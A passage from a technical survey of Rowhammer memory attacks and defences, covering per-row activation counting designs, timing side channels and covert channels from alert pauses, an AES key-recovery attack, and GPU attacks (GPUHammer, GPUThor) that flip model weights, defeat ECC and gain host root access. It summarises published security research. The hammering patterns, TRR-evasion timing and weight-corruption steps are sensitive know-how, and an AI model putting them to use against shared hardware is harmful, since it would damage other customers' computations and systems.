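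An earlier analysis put the lowest threshold between 10 and 17. It left out the activations of the last row at the end of the attack and those caused by the mitigating refreshes. At thresholds this low, these activations can determine whether a chip is safe.

### MOAT, QPRAC and Chronus

Three designs have a calculated upper bound on the activations a row can receive. They differ mainly in how many rows the chip records and how long it can delay the controller.

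MOAT, a design by Qureshi and Qazi, tracks the row with the most activations in each bank, provided it has more than 32. Every five refresh intervals, the chip refreshes the tracked row's neighbours as part of the ordinary refreshes. If any row exceeds 64 activations, the chip sends an alert and immediately refreshes that row's neighbours. MOAT needs only seven bytes of additional fast memory per bank because the activation counters are stored in the rows themselves.

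MOAT also resets counters during ordinary refreshes, so that harmless programs don't gradually push them to the limit. The chip refreshes rows in groups, and resetting the counter of a group's last row before refreshing its neighbour in the next group could expose that neighbour to almost twice the permitted number of activations. MOAT therefore keeps copies of the last two counters in each group until it has refreshed the next group.

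QPRAC, by Woo and colleagues, keeps a queue of the five rows with the highest counts in each bank. A newly activated row replaces the lowest of them if its own count is higher. The queue is normally full, but attackers can't use this to hide a row, as they could in Panopticon. If a dangerous row drops out of the queue, its counter remains in memory. The chip compares that count with the queue again the next time the row is activated, and the row can't become more dangerous before then.

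An alert stops the whole channel because the controller cannot identify which bank caused it. QPRAC uses the pause to refresh the neighbours of the row with the highest count in every other bank, even if that count is below the limit, which prevents many later alerts. QPRAC also counts its mitigating refreshes as activations to protect against Half-Double.

*Chronus* (Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues, 2025) changes the alert protocol so that the chip maintains the alert until it has repaired every row over the limit. It also removes the minimum number of activations between alerts. The attacker can then use only the three activations before the first RFM command, however many rows are close to the limit, so a limit of 16 is enough for a threshold of 20.

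Chronus stores the counters in a separate block of 64 rows in each bank, which takes up 0.05 percent of the bank's capacity. The chip can update a counter there while it opens the data row, so closing a row takes no longer than without PRAC. However, activating the counter rows uses energy, and they also need protection from Rowhammer. Chronus proposes options for this that include leaving empty rows between them.

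| | MOAT | QPRAC | Chronus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows remembered per bank | 1, plus the one under repair | 5 | 4 |
| Rows repaired in a bank per alert | 1 | 1, 2 or 4 | all rows at or over the limit |
| Example of a limit and the threshold it can handle | 64 for 99 | 32 for 71 | 16 for 20 |
| Lowest threshold claimed | 40 to 50 | 22 | 20, the lowest tested |
| Works with the standard alert protocol | yes | yes | no |

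The QPRAC example uses one RFM command per alert, but QPRAC's minimum of 22 requires four. Canpolat and colleagues find a similar minimum of 20 for standard PRAC, also with four commands.

These thresholds are the number of activations of any one row, so for an attack from both sides the right comparison is the double-sided threshold. The thresholds for all three designs are far below the 5,000 to 12,000 activations of recent DDR5 chips. Manufacturers could choose much higher limits today and lower them for later generations. But the guarantees hold only if the manufacturer knows the threshold of its weakest row. They also don't cover RowPress, which MOAT and QPRAC leave to other measures.

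### Cheaper counters and shorter pauses

Later designs try to reduce PRAC's overhead without weakening its protection. *CnC-PRAC* (Lin, Woo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the separate counter rows of Chronus. Normally, the chip must activate a counter row each time it activates a data row. But thousands of counters share only 64 rows, so several updates often go to the same row within a short time. CnC-PRAC buffers the updates and applies them together once four belong to the same counter row.

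This reduces the activations of counter rows by about three quarters, with a shared buffer of 192 bytes per bank. An ordinary cache of recently used counters would need to be much larger, because half of all activations in the tested programs are spread over more than 7,500 rows per bank.

CnC-PRAC lets the stored counts lag behind the true ones by at most four activations, and lowers the alert limit from 32 to 28 to compensate. It can handle a Rowhammer threshold of 66, the same as QPRAC with an alert limit of 32 and additional repairs during ordinary refreshes.

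*PRACtical* (Nazaraliyev, Ganjisaffar and colleagues, 2025) leaves the counters in the data rows and uses the division of each bank into subarrays. While the chip updates a counter in one subarray, the controller can open a row in another. The controller has to wait for the update only if it needs the same subarray again.

PRACtical also avoids stopping the whole channel. After an alert, the controller reads a register that shows which banks need repairs, then uses a new kind of RFM command that stops only those banks. In simulations of memory-intensive programs, an average of 1.16 out of 64 banks needed a repair at any one time. PRACtical criticises repairing rows in all banks during an alert because this tripled the number of repair refreshes. QPRAC's results show that doing so prevents later alerts, but this matters less if an alert no longer stops the other banks.

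PrISM, which Woo and colleagues propose in *Loaded Dice*, uses alert back-off without a counter for every row. Like MINT, it samples activations at random, but it also keeps a history of rows that it sampled and didn't repair. For a double-sided threshold of 500, it samples 7 of every 72 activations and keeps the samples from the last 41 groups of 72. An aggressor row that appears in every group has a more than 98 percent chance of being in this history. When the chip samples a row already in the history, it schedules an additional repair, and it sends an alert if such repairs wait too long.

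PrISM needs 625 bytes per bank at this threshold. It can use a low rate of RFM commands in normal operation because ordinary programs rarely return to the same rows often enough to cause alerts. Like MINT, it offers a statistical guarantee. Its designers aim for one failure in 10,000 years of continuous attack on a bank, whereas a correct PRAC design rules out failures below its calculated threshold.

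### No known products with PRAC

As of late 2026, no product on sale is publicly known to enable PRAC, though the evidence comes mainly from research papers rather than manufacturers' announcements. *Loaded Dice*, a 2026 paper by Woo and colleagues, calls PRAC's commercial adoption uncertain because it slows memory accesses and requires larger chips. The paper cites an early Samsung estimate that per-row counters would enlarge the main part of a memory chip by about 9 percent.

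The first measurements of PRAC's effect on real computers also used chips without PRAC. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware*, whose authors included two Samsung employees, measured the slowdown from PRAC's longer precharge time by changing the memory timings in the firmware settings of Intel desktop PCs to match PRAC's. This method could not measure the protection PRAC provides.

PRAC requires the controller to use different timings and respond to alerts, so the makers of memory, processors and firmware all have to support it. A manufacturer could therefore hardly introduce it unnoticed, unlike the details of TRR. Woo and colleagues expect DDR5 to remain the dominant type of memory for several years. They expect PRAC to become more common with DDR5's successor, DDR6, which may make it mandatory.

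## Slowdowns and information leaks caused by activation counting

PRAC's alerts stop a row from reaching the Rowhammer threshold, but each alert also pauses memory traffic. An attacker can choose when to trigger an alert, because it follows a known number of activations of one row. The pause affects every program on the same memory channel, even those whose data is in other banks. Attackers can use these pauses to slow other programs down, or watch for them to learn what other programs are doing. No known product on sale enables PRAC, so researchers have studied these attacks in simulations.

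### How much time an attacker can take

Suppose an attacker activates one row continuously, at 52 nanoseconds per activation. Each alert adds 180 nanoseconds of normal traffic and a pause of 350 nanoseconds per RFM command, and then the count starts again from zero. With a limit of *L* activations and *N* RFM commands per alert, the share of time lost is

350*N* ÷ (52*L* + 180 + 350*N*)

| Limit | One RFM command | Four RFM commands |
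|---|---|---|
| 64 activations | 350 ÷ 3,858 ≈ 9% | 1,400 ÷ 4,908 ≈ 29% |
| 16 activations | 350 ÷ 1,362 ≈ 26% | 1,400 ÷ 2,412 ≈ 58% |

An attacker can do more damage by preparing rows in several banks and setting off their alerts one after another. With one RFM command per alert and the minimum of one activation between alerts, the alerts would stop the channel for 350 of every 582 nanoseconds, or 60 percent of the time. Qureshi and Qazi staggered alerts this way in their work on MOAT. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, this reduced throughput by 24 percent with four banks and by up to 52 percent with 17.

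Nazaraliyev and colleagues also simulated ordinary programs alongside an attacker who caused a fixed number of alerts in every refresh interval. One alert per interval, about what a limit of 64 allows, slowed most programs by 20 to 30 percent. Three alerts slowed several programs by more than 80 percent. Each 350-nanosecond pause takes up only 9 percent of an interval, so the pauses must also have indirect effects. Requests probably pile up during a pause and then compete with the attacker's accesses. With PRACtical, which stops only the banks that need a repair, the slowdown stayed below 6 percent even with three alerts. The remaining slowdown mainly affected programs that used the same banks as the attacker.

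RFM used without PRAC has a similar weakness, because one busy bank can make the controller stop all the others. Taneja and Qureshi (2025), in *RogueRFM*, simulated a system in which each program had its own banks. By keeping one bank busy, an attacker caused 1.37 RFM commands per refresh interval at one setting and 2.6 at a stricter one. Each command took 410 nanoseconds, so together they blocked the memory for 14 and 27 percent of the time. Other programs slowed by 14.7 and 27.7 percent on average, and the worst affected by 67 percent. Limiting how often each processor core could activate rows in a bank reduced the averages to 10.2 and 14.2 percent. The limit slowed ordinary programs by less than 1 percent.

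### BreakHammer and the search for the responsible thread

PRACtical requires changes to the memory chips. BreakHammer, a design that Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2024), in *BreakHammer*, describe, needs changes only in the processor. It doesn't prevent bit flips itself. It works alongside PRAC, RFM or another defence and slows down the hardware thread, one of the instruction streams a processor runs in parallel, that causes the most interruptions:

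1. BreakHammer counts the activations that each thread causes.
2. At each alert, it divides one point among the threads in proportion to their activations since the previous alert.
3. A thread becomes a suspect if it has at least 32 points and its score is more than 65 percent above the average.
4. BreakHammer cuts the number of cache misses that the suspect can have in progress to a tenth. The thread can still use data in the cache. It gets its full allowance back after 64 milliseconds without suspicion.

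The simulations ran one attacker beside three ordinary programs, with a Rowhammer threshold of 1,000. Averaged over eight defences, the ordinary programs performed 84.6 percent better with BreakHammer than without it. In tests without an attacker, BreakHammer wrongly flagged a harmless program in 2.2 percent of the simulations at this threshold, and in 18.7 percent across all thresholds from 4,000 down to 64. These mistakes had little effect on average performance, but in the worst case they increased unfairness between programs by 36.4 percent.

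An attacker with many threads can raise the average score and so look less unusual. If the attacker controls a share *f* of the threads, and all of them have the same score *a* while harmless threads have the score *b*, they avoid suspicion as long as

*a* < 1.65 × (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

An attacker who controls half the threads can raise each one's score to 4.7 times that of a harmless thread without being suspected. Above 61 percent, BreakHammer never suspects the attacker. Canpolat and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need more than 90 percent of the threads, but that figure assumes a stricter setting that allows scores only 5 percent above the average. They suggest that the operating system could add up the scores of all threads belonging to one user.

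Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect some attacks to evade BreakHammer when it is used with PRAC, because an alert doesn't identify the bank that caused it. For example, if an attacker activates one row 64 times while a harmless program activates 200 different rows once each, the harmless program gets 76 percent of the blame. BreakHammer improved performance with PRAC in the simulations, but an attacker who kept the total number of activations low would be a harder test.

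### Reading another program's activation counts

A program can detect a pause by timing its own memory accesses. In simulations reported in *When Mitigations Backfire* (Woo and Saileshwar, 2025), an access that coincided with an alert took 545 nanoseconds on average with one RFM command and 1,669 with four. If two programs share a row, one can also work out exactly how many times the other has activated it by counting its own activations before the alert. With a limit of 256, a program that causes an alert after 49 activations can infer that the other program had activated the row 207 times. Programs can share a row because a row typically holds 8 kilobytes, while operating systems often assign memory in pages of 4 kilobytes.

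Woo and Saileshwar used this to recover part of a secret key from a program that encrypted data with AES, a widely used encryption standard. The program used an older method that looks up values in tables, and its lookups were already known to leak information through the processor's cache. Each table covered 16 DRAM rows. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker has the program encrypt about 200 messages that all have the same first byte. In the first round of encryption, this byte and the first byte of the key determine one of the table lookups, so that lookup always goes to the same row.
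2. The attacker keeps removing the tables from the cache, so that the lookups reach the DRAM. The chosen row receives about twice as many activations as the others.
3. The attacker then activates each of the 16 rows once in turn, and repeats this until one of them causes an alert. This is the row that the program used most.

The row's position reveals four of the eight bits in the first key byte. Repeating the attack for the other bytes gives 64 of the key's 128 bits, which reduces the number of possible keys from 2^128 to 2^64. The attacker needs data in the same rows as the tables and has to clear the cache at the right times.

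Two cooperating programs can also use the pauses as a covert channel, which lets them exchange data by bypassing the system's isolation. The sender causes a pause to transmit a 1 and stays idle for a 0. Bostancı, Canpolat and colleagues (2025) call their attacks of this kind LeakyHammer in *Understanding and Mitigating Covert and Side Channel Vulnerabilities Introduced by RowHammer Defenses*. The table compares simulated channels without interference from other programs.

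| Channel | Cause of a pause | What both programs must share | Kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Saileshwar, one bit at a time | 256 activations of a row | a memory channel | 41 |
| Woo and Saileshwar, exact counts | 256 activations of a row | a row | 124 |
| Bostancı and colleagues, PRAC | 128 activations of a row | a rank | 39 |
| Bostancı and colleagues, RFM | 40 activations of a bank | banks that pause together | 49 |
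| Taneja and Qureshi, RFM | activations of a bank, counted by the controller | half a memory channel | about 256 |

The older DRAMA attack detects whether a row is open. It reaches about 2,100 kilobits per second but requires both programs to use the same bank. Giving each program separate banks blocks DRAMA but not the channels that rely on pauses across many banks.

Errors reduce the useful data rate. Bostancı and colleagues calculate channel capacity from the error probability *e* as

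capacity = raw bit rate × (1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

Artificial traffic with about ten times as many row activations as four memory-intensive programs cause produced a 5 percent error rate in the PRAC channel and reduced its capacity from 38.6 to 27.8 kilobits per second. The RFM channel still had a capacity of 46.2 kilobits per second, but it deteriorated sooner as traffic increased, because every access to a bank can raise that bank's count.

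Shorter pauses are harder to detect but don't close the channel. With one RFM command instead of four, a pause resembled an ordinary refresh, and capacity fell to 10.9 kilobits per second. Capacity rose to 21.5 when the receiver filtered out refreshes by their regular timing. The channel disappeared only when the pause was shorter than 10 nanoseconds, but refreshing an aggressor's neighbours takes at least 192 nanoseconds.

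Bostancı and colleagues also tried to identify websites from the alerts that a browser causes. They recorded the browser's memory accesses 50 times for each of 11 popular sites and replayed them in a simulated system with a Rowhammer threshold of 64. Their best machine-learning model identified the site in 80 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for guessing. The attacker didn't need to share a row with the browser, but choosing among 11 known sites is much easier than recognising any site on the web.

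### Pausing on a fixed schedule

The leak disappears if pauses no longer depend on what programs do. In Woo and Saileshwar's TPRAC design, the controller sends RFM commands at fixed times, and the chip uses each one to repair the most activated row in every bank. The commands come often enough that no row can reach the alert limit. At a Rowhammer threshold of 1,024, the controller must send one every 6.2 microseconds, which takes up 5.6 percent of the memory's time. Bostancı and colleagues' FR-RFM design also uses a fixed schedule.

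The other proposal, RIAC, starts each counter at a random value, so the receiver can't tell how many activations came from the sender. This reduced the capacity of the covert channel by 86 percent. The table shows the average slowdown of ordinary programs.

| Rowhammer threshold | TPRAC | FR-RFM | RIAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3.4% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 128 | 22.6% | more than 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 64 | not tested | 94.5% | 46.6% |

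The first column isn't directly comparable with the others because Woo and Saileshwar measured the slowdown against memory with PRAC's timings but no alerts, whereas Bostancı and colleagues measured it against memory with no Rowhammer defence. TPRAC slowed programs by 0.6 percent at a threshold of 4,096, so the slowdown from a fixed schedule would be acceptable on today's DDR5 chips, whose thresholds are at least 5,000. A fixed schedule would also prevent an attacker from adding pauses to slow other programs.

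Giving each program its own banks would also close the channel, provided that a pause affected only the bank that needed it. PRACtical's selective pauses could make this possible, but they aren't part of the current DDR5 standard.

### JENGA and systems with deadlines

An aircraft or medical device may have to finish a task by a fixed deadline, so its designers calculate the longest time each task can take. Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) show in *JENGA* that PRAC can invalidate this calculation. They tested only PRAC, with one RFM command per alert and a threshold of 128, in a simulated single-core system without a cache or an operating system.

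The attacker controls a low-priority task and activates many adjacent rows in its own memory until each row's counter is one below the limit. One more activation causes an alert. The chip then refreshes the neighbouring rows, which raises their counters to the limit and causes more alerts. The standard requires an activation between alerts, so the series continues only when a program accesses memory. The next task to run therefore keeps the series going with its own accesses, and the alerts delay it.

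If each RFM command deals with one aggressor row, the additional delay from these commands is at most

min(prepared rows, memory accesses by the task) × 365 nanoseconds

A task that makes 10,000 memory accesses could lose up to 3.65 milliseconds. In the simulations, the attack delayed tasks by up to 200 percent of their worst-case time. When every counter started one below the limit, one program took 249 percent longer, while programs that rarely accessed memory were hardly affected.

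The attacker has to know the counter values and allow for how ordinary refreshes change them. Abgrall and colleagues suggest inferring the values from the timing of pauses, but didn't simulate this step. They assume that ordinary refreshes never reset the counters. This matters because preparing all 65,536 rows of a bank takes at least 0.43 seconds, far longer than a refresh window. MOAT resets counters during refresh, which would limit the attacker to roughly 4,300 prepared rows per bank and the delay to about 1.6 milliseconds.

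Designers of such systems have to assume the worst possible counter values at the start of each task, because they can't rely on average slowdowns. Abgrall and colleagues derive a time limit from this assumption, and no task exceeded it in their attack simulations. A fixed schedule of pauses would be easier to include in the calculation, but the pauses would still take time.

### Accelerators shared between users

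Pauses for Rowhammer repairs can also slow programs on graphics processors (GPUs). In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used RFM to slow GPU applications by a factor of more than 4.8 on average. One customer on a shared accelerator could therefore disrupt another's work without flipping any bits. The key-recovery and website experiments are less informative about accelerators because they simulated ordinary processors with DDR5 memory. Whether similar leaks are possible on a particular accelerator depends on which banks pause together and how precisely one customer's program can time its memory accesses.

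## GDDR6 graphics cards and the attacks from GPUHammer to GPUThor

Until 2025, every published Rowhammer attack had flipped bits in a computer's main memory. Graphics cards have their own memory, and many workstation and consumer cards use a type called GDDR6. GPUHammer, which Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto published in August 2025, was the first attack to flip bits in graphics card memory, and it produced eight flips. About a year later, the same group's GPUThor attack produced tens of thousands, enough to get past the error correction that Nvidia had recommended as a defence.

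### Why GPUs looked hard to hammer

An attacker needs to find rows that share a bank, but Nvidia doesn't disclose how its GPUs assign addresses to banks and rows, and it hides physical addresses even from administrators. Lin and colleagues worked out the assignment by timing pairs of memory accesses, which take longer when they go to different rows in the same bank.

Slow memory reads were a bigger problem. A read takes about 300 nanoseconds on a GPU, compared with about 60 on a CPU. A program that waited for each read before starting the next managed only about 100,000 activations in 32 milliseconds. The card's target row refresh (TRR) could track 16 rows, so an attacker needed at least 17 to overfill it. That left fewer than 6,000 activations for each row, but the most sensitive cell the researchers found needed 12,300 to flip.

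Hammering from many threads in parallel made up for the GPU's slow reads, reaching 620,000 activations in 32 milliseconds, close to the theoretical maximum of about 700,000. Synchronising the pattern with refresh lowered the rate to 24 activations per refresh interval. The researchers attacked an RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory and measured a refresh interval of 1,407 nanoseconds, with about 16,384 intervals in each refresh window. The card therefore refreshes every row within 23 milliseconds, sooner than the 32 that the standard requires. Hammering 24 rows once per interval activates each row about 16,400 times before the victim's next refresh, just enough to flip the weakest cells.

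The researchers hammered four banks for about 30 hours each. They found eight bit flips, at least one in every bank and each in a different row. Six went from 0 to 1, the direction that does the most damage to small model weights.

### One wrong bit in an image classifier

Lin and colleagues then used the flips against ResNet50 and four other image classifiers with float16 weights. The attacker's program and the classifier took turns on the same card in slices of 250 milliseconds, long enough for about ten refresh windows of hammering. The classifier used a common memory manager that quickly reuses freed memory, so the attacker could get model weights placed on a vulnerable cell. The researchers made 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight on that cell, which took about half an hour. The table shows the worst result for a flip in the top exponent bit, directly below the sign bit.

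| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time. The flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, which makes any sum that includes it far too large.

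The attacker needed only a few attempts to find a weight that mattered. On average, the models lost 20 percent of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99 percent after eight. Flipping a second cell at the same bit position did similar damage. Flips in mantissa bits reduced accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. None of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models with 32-bit weights were hardly affected, though a longer search would probably have found a suitable cell.

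### Nvidia's advice and the cost of ECC

Nvidia confirmed the vulnerability and, in a July 2025 security notice, recommended enabling error-correcting code (ECC), which is optional on these cards and normally off. GPUHammer caused only single-bit errors, which ECC would have corrected.

The GPU stores the check bits in a reserved part of the card's ordinary memory. Two bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data take up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000. Reading and writing them also takes time. In tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC reduced the A6000's memory bandwidth by up to 12 percent and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. They considered this overhead reasonable for stopping the attack.

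Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *GPUBreach* that two cloud providers offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. For GPUThor, the group later rented cards from a provider that gave customers no way to enable ECC.

### From the card's memory to the host's

Three attacks published in 2026 used Rowhammer flips to take over the page tables that a GPU keeps in its own memory, and from there reached the host computer's memory. All three have only been shown to work with ECC off. Hu, Brown and colleagues, in *GDDRHammer*, found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, with an average of 1,032 per gigabyte on the vulnerable ones. Their attack accessed all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average. GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach found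 only 34 flips in six banks of an A6000, nine of them usable. The IOMMU restricts which areas of main memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked with it switched off, but GPUBreach gave the attacker root access even with it on. Nvidia's driver trusted data in the area the card could write to, so false data there could make the driver overwrite protected memory.

### How uneven patterns raised the number of flips

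GPUHammer activated aggressors and decoys equally often, once per refresh interval, which limited each aggressor row to about 16,400 activations per 32-millisecond refresh window. With intervals of 1.9 microseconds, the longest the standard allows, the limit would be about 16,800. The most sensitive cells that Lin and colleagues measured on four types of card needed between 12,300 and 15,800 activations, so the attacker had at most a third more activations than necessary and could not flip a cell that needed 17,000.

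The Blacksmith attack on DDR4 avoided this limit by activating the aggressor rows more often than the decoys. Repeating an access on a GPU doesn't have this effect, because the hardware often merges repeated reads of a row into a single activation. Lin and colleagues distributed the reads among threads so that each read caused its own activation. But more than two activations per interval produced fewer flips, because they left too few decoys in the pattern to divert TRR.

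They solved this by finding out how often TRR acts. They took a cell they could already flip and stretched the hammering pattern over more refresh intervals, keeping the average number of activations per interval the same. The cell flipped reliably with patterns of 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 18, 24 and 36 intervals. All these numbers divide 72, so the chips probably perform a mitigating refresh only about once every 72 intervals. Earlier GPU attacks had assumed one could happen in every interval.

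Because a mitigating refresh comes every 72 intervals, it always falls at the same point in a six-interval pattern. An attacker who activates only decoys just before that point can displace the aggressor row from TRR's 16-row record. With a five-interval pattern, which doesn't divide 72 evenly, the mitigating refresh would come two intervals later in the pattern each time and would soon follow an interval with aggressor activations.

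GPUThor's pattern lasts six intervals. The first five contain 40 activations of the aggressor rows, mixed with decoys, and the sixth contains only decoys. Over a refresh window, this comes to

16,384 × 40 ÷ 6 ≈ 109,000 activations

or roughly seven to nine times as many as the most sensitive cells need. The researchers give the maximum as 110,000.

Flips became rare when the victim row's neighbours received more than about seven activations per interval, whether the attacker hammered one neighbour or divided the activations between both. Lin and colleagues suspect that the chip always refreshes a row if its two neighbours receive a large enough share of the activations between mitigations, perhaps a third, which would be eight of the 24 in each interval.

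The researchers ran both patterns on four workstation cards with ECC off, and hammered four banks on each for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Fewest activations for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 12,400 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 13,600 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 15,800 |
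| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 12,300 |

The A5000 had by far the most flips, even though its most sensitive cell needed more activations to flip than any other card's. The last column covers only the most sensitive cell found on each card, while the number of flips depends on how many cells flip below 110,000 activations. The range in that column is narrow partly because the researchers measured thresholds on cells that GPUHammer had already flipped, and GPUHammer can't flip a cell that needs more than about 16,400 activations.

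The A5000's memory is nearly as vulnerable as the worst DDR4 module in the Blacksmith tests, which had about 554,000 flips per gigabyte. The low flip counts in the first GPU attacks had made GDDR6 seem much more resistant than it is.

More bit flips also made the page-table attack faster, because the attacker found a usable flip sooner. On the A6000, the whole attack took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's pattern, most of it spent searching for a suitable cell, and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

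### Why ECC stopped being enough

The chance that two flips fall into the same block, where ECC can't repair them, rises with the square of the number of flips. If a bank has *W* blocks and *n* flips at random positions, the expected number of blocks with two flips is roughly

*n*² ÷ (2*W*)

A bank on the A6000 holds 128 megabytes, or about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes. GDDRHammer found 95 flips per bank on one such card, which gives 0.0005 double flips (two flips in the same block) per bank. At that rate, an attacker would have to search about five complete cards to find one. GPUThor's average of 14,311 flips per bank gives 12 double flips per bank.

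The same calculation for all four cards comes close to what Lin and colleagues found:

| Card | Double flips expected in four banks | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 266 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 49 | 53 |

GPUThor seems to defeat ECC mainly by producing so many flips that some land in the same block. The paper reports 387 double flips in all, and two triple flips, both on the A5000. These were counted with ECC off, assuming that each 16-byte block has its own check bits. ECC would still have repaired about 99.6 percent of the flips on the four cards.

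### What the card does with ECC on

Nvidia doesn't disclose its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred its structure from the errors they caused on an A6000 with ECC enabled. Every uncorrectable error involved at least two flips within 32 bytes. But the card sometimes corrected two flips within 32 bytes at once, which a single SECDED code couldn't do. The researchers concluded that each half of the 32 bytes has its own SECDED code, with one byte of check bits. The halves don't consist of adjacent bytes.

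This can't be the whole explanation, because a standard SECDED code with eight check bits can protect only 120 data bits, and 16 bytes contain 128. Eight check bits have 256 possible combinations, but the code can use only half of them to identify single errors, since otherwise some double errors would look like single ones. Eight of those 128 combinations identify errors in the check bits themselves, which leaves 120 for the data. Either Nvidia's code is organised somewhat differently, or it wrongly "corrects" a few double errors and reports them as repaired.

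In four banks with ECC on, the researchers caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card and makes the card unusable until someone resets it. This alone is enough to disrupt a service. The attack caused 23.5 such errors per day of hammering, or about one an hour, and a study of cloud GPUs put the average time to restore a machine at 0.3 hours. The card would therefore be out of service for

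0.3 ÷ (24 ÷ 23.5 + 0.3) ≈ 23 percent

of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. The researchers estimate that an A5000 would have such an error every 20 minutes.

After each uncorrectable error, the card retires the affected row and uses a spare from the next reset. Each bank has only eight spare rows. On the A6000, the ninth error came within 18 hours, and the card then reported a failure that qualifies it for warranty replacement. Weak rows found after that remain in use.

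Three bit flips in one block caused the silent corruption. As in the 0111 example at the beginning, the decoder treated them as a single error. It changed a fourth bit and reported a successful repair, so the program continued with wrong data.

### Root access despite ECC

Lin and colleagues used both kinds of error to gain root access on the A6000's host computer. The silent corruption let them use the GPUBreach method almost unchanged, because nothing interrupted the attacker's program. The method worked even with the IOMMU on.

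The card shuts down when it detects an uncorrectable error, but too slowly to make the error harmless. The shutdown takes about 10 milliseconds, and during that time programs on the GPU can still use the corrupted data. The attack needed less than one millisecond to change the host's memory, and the attacker kept root access after the GPU program had crashed. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were suitable for the attack. This version worked only with the IOMMU off, which the researchers describe as a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

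Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. Both versions assume that the attacker has already used another weakness to learn certain addresses in the operating system's memory. They also assume that no other user is active on the card, which makes data placement predictable. The only evidence that an attacker can defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is one silent corruption on one card. Triple flips may be more common on the A5000, but the researchers could not test this because they could not turn on its ECC.

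### The risk to models in use

All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, which someone who can only send questions to a language model can't do. The danger comes from another customer who shares the card, or from an intruder who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

With ECC off, such an attacker can also steal a model's weights or alter the code that runs it. Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to read the weights of a language model from a running server. After GPUBreach had given them access to the card's memory, they also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix calculations. The accuracy of the same five classifiers fell to about 0.1 percent, while their running time changed by less than 7 percent. Regularly checking the weights for changes would not have revealed the attack, because the weights were still correct.

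ECC removes the easiest attack on weights, the single flip in an exponent. A double flip usually stops the card, so users get no answer instead of a wrong one. To change weights without a crash, the attacker normally needs a triple flip, which leaves four wrong bits in a block of eight float16 weights. Eight of the block's 128 bits are top exponent bits. If the four wrong bits were at random positions, the chance of hitting at least one of those would be

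1 − (120 ÷ 128)^4 ≈ 23 percent

Damaging a model this way would take a lot of searching because there are so few triple flips. Root access is a more serious threat because a program that controls the whole computer can copy or replace the model without flipping any weights.

### Nvidia's second notice and the researchers' advice

Lin and colleagues reported GPUThor to Nvidia on 29 April 2026. Nvidia asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the notice to 21 August and the release of the exploit code to 15 November. The group had reported GPUBreach to Nvidia in November 2025, and Nvidia replied that it might update its 2025 notice.

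The researchers now consider ECC insufficient on its own. For future cards, they recommend stronger error-correcting codes, refresh management, per-row activation counting, or a defence in the GPU's memory controller. According to Hu and colleagues, the GDDR6 standard already includes refresh management. But owners can't add any of these defences to a card they have bought.

New drivers could help existing cards. Lin and colleagues suggest keeping page tables away from memory that users control and having the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. The first measure would block the known page-table attacks, and the second would stop GPUBreach's route around the IOMMU. Neither would protect model weights from direct bit flips, so ECC would still be necessary.

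Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors or retired rows, since an attacker usually causes many ordinary errors before finding a useful one. But the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the card doesn't retire a row after a silent corruption. On an A6000, an administrator would have about four days to notice the search for suitable cells, but less than two minutes once the final attack began.

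## HBM accelerators and newer graphics memory

The graphics cards on which attackers have flipped bits all use GDDR6. Companies mostly run large models on data-centre accelerators such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use high bandwidth memory (HBM). Tests on laboratory boards showed that HBM2, the second generation, is vulnerable to Rowhammer. Nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer flip on an accelerator with HBM, but few have tried, and researchers have hardly examined newer generations of HBM.

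### Stacked dies and heat

An HBM chip is a stack of DRAM dies (thin pieces of silicon) on top of a base die, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The stack has several independent channels, each with its own banks. Inside a die, the cells form rows and columns as in other DRAM, so activating a row disturbs its neighbours in the same way.

Stacking could still affect Rowhammer. The dies in one stack may differ in quality, which would make some channels more vulnerable than others. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack than from separate chips, and heat made RowPress much worse in DDR4. Its effect in HBM is unclear because the most detailed HBM2 study did not vary the temperature.

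### Thresholds in six HBM2 chips

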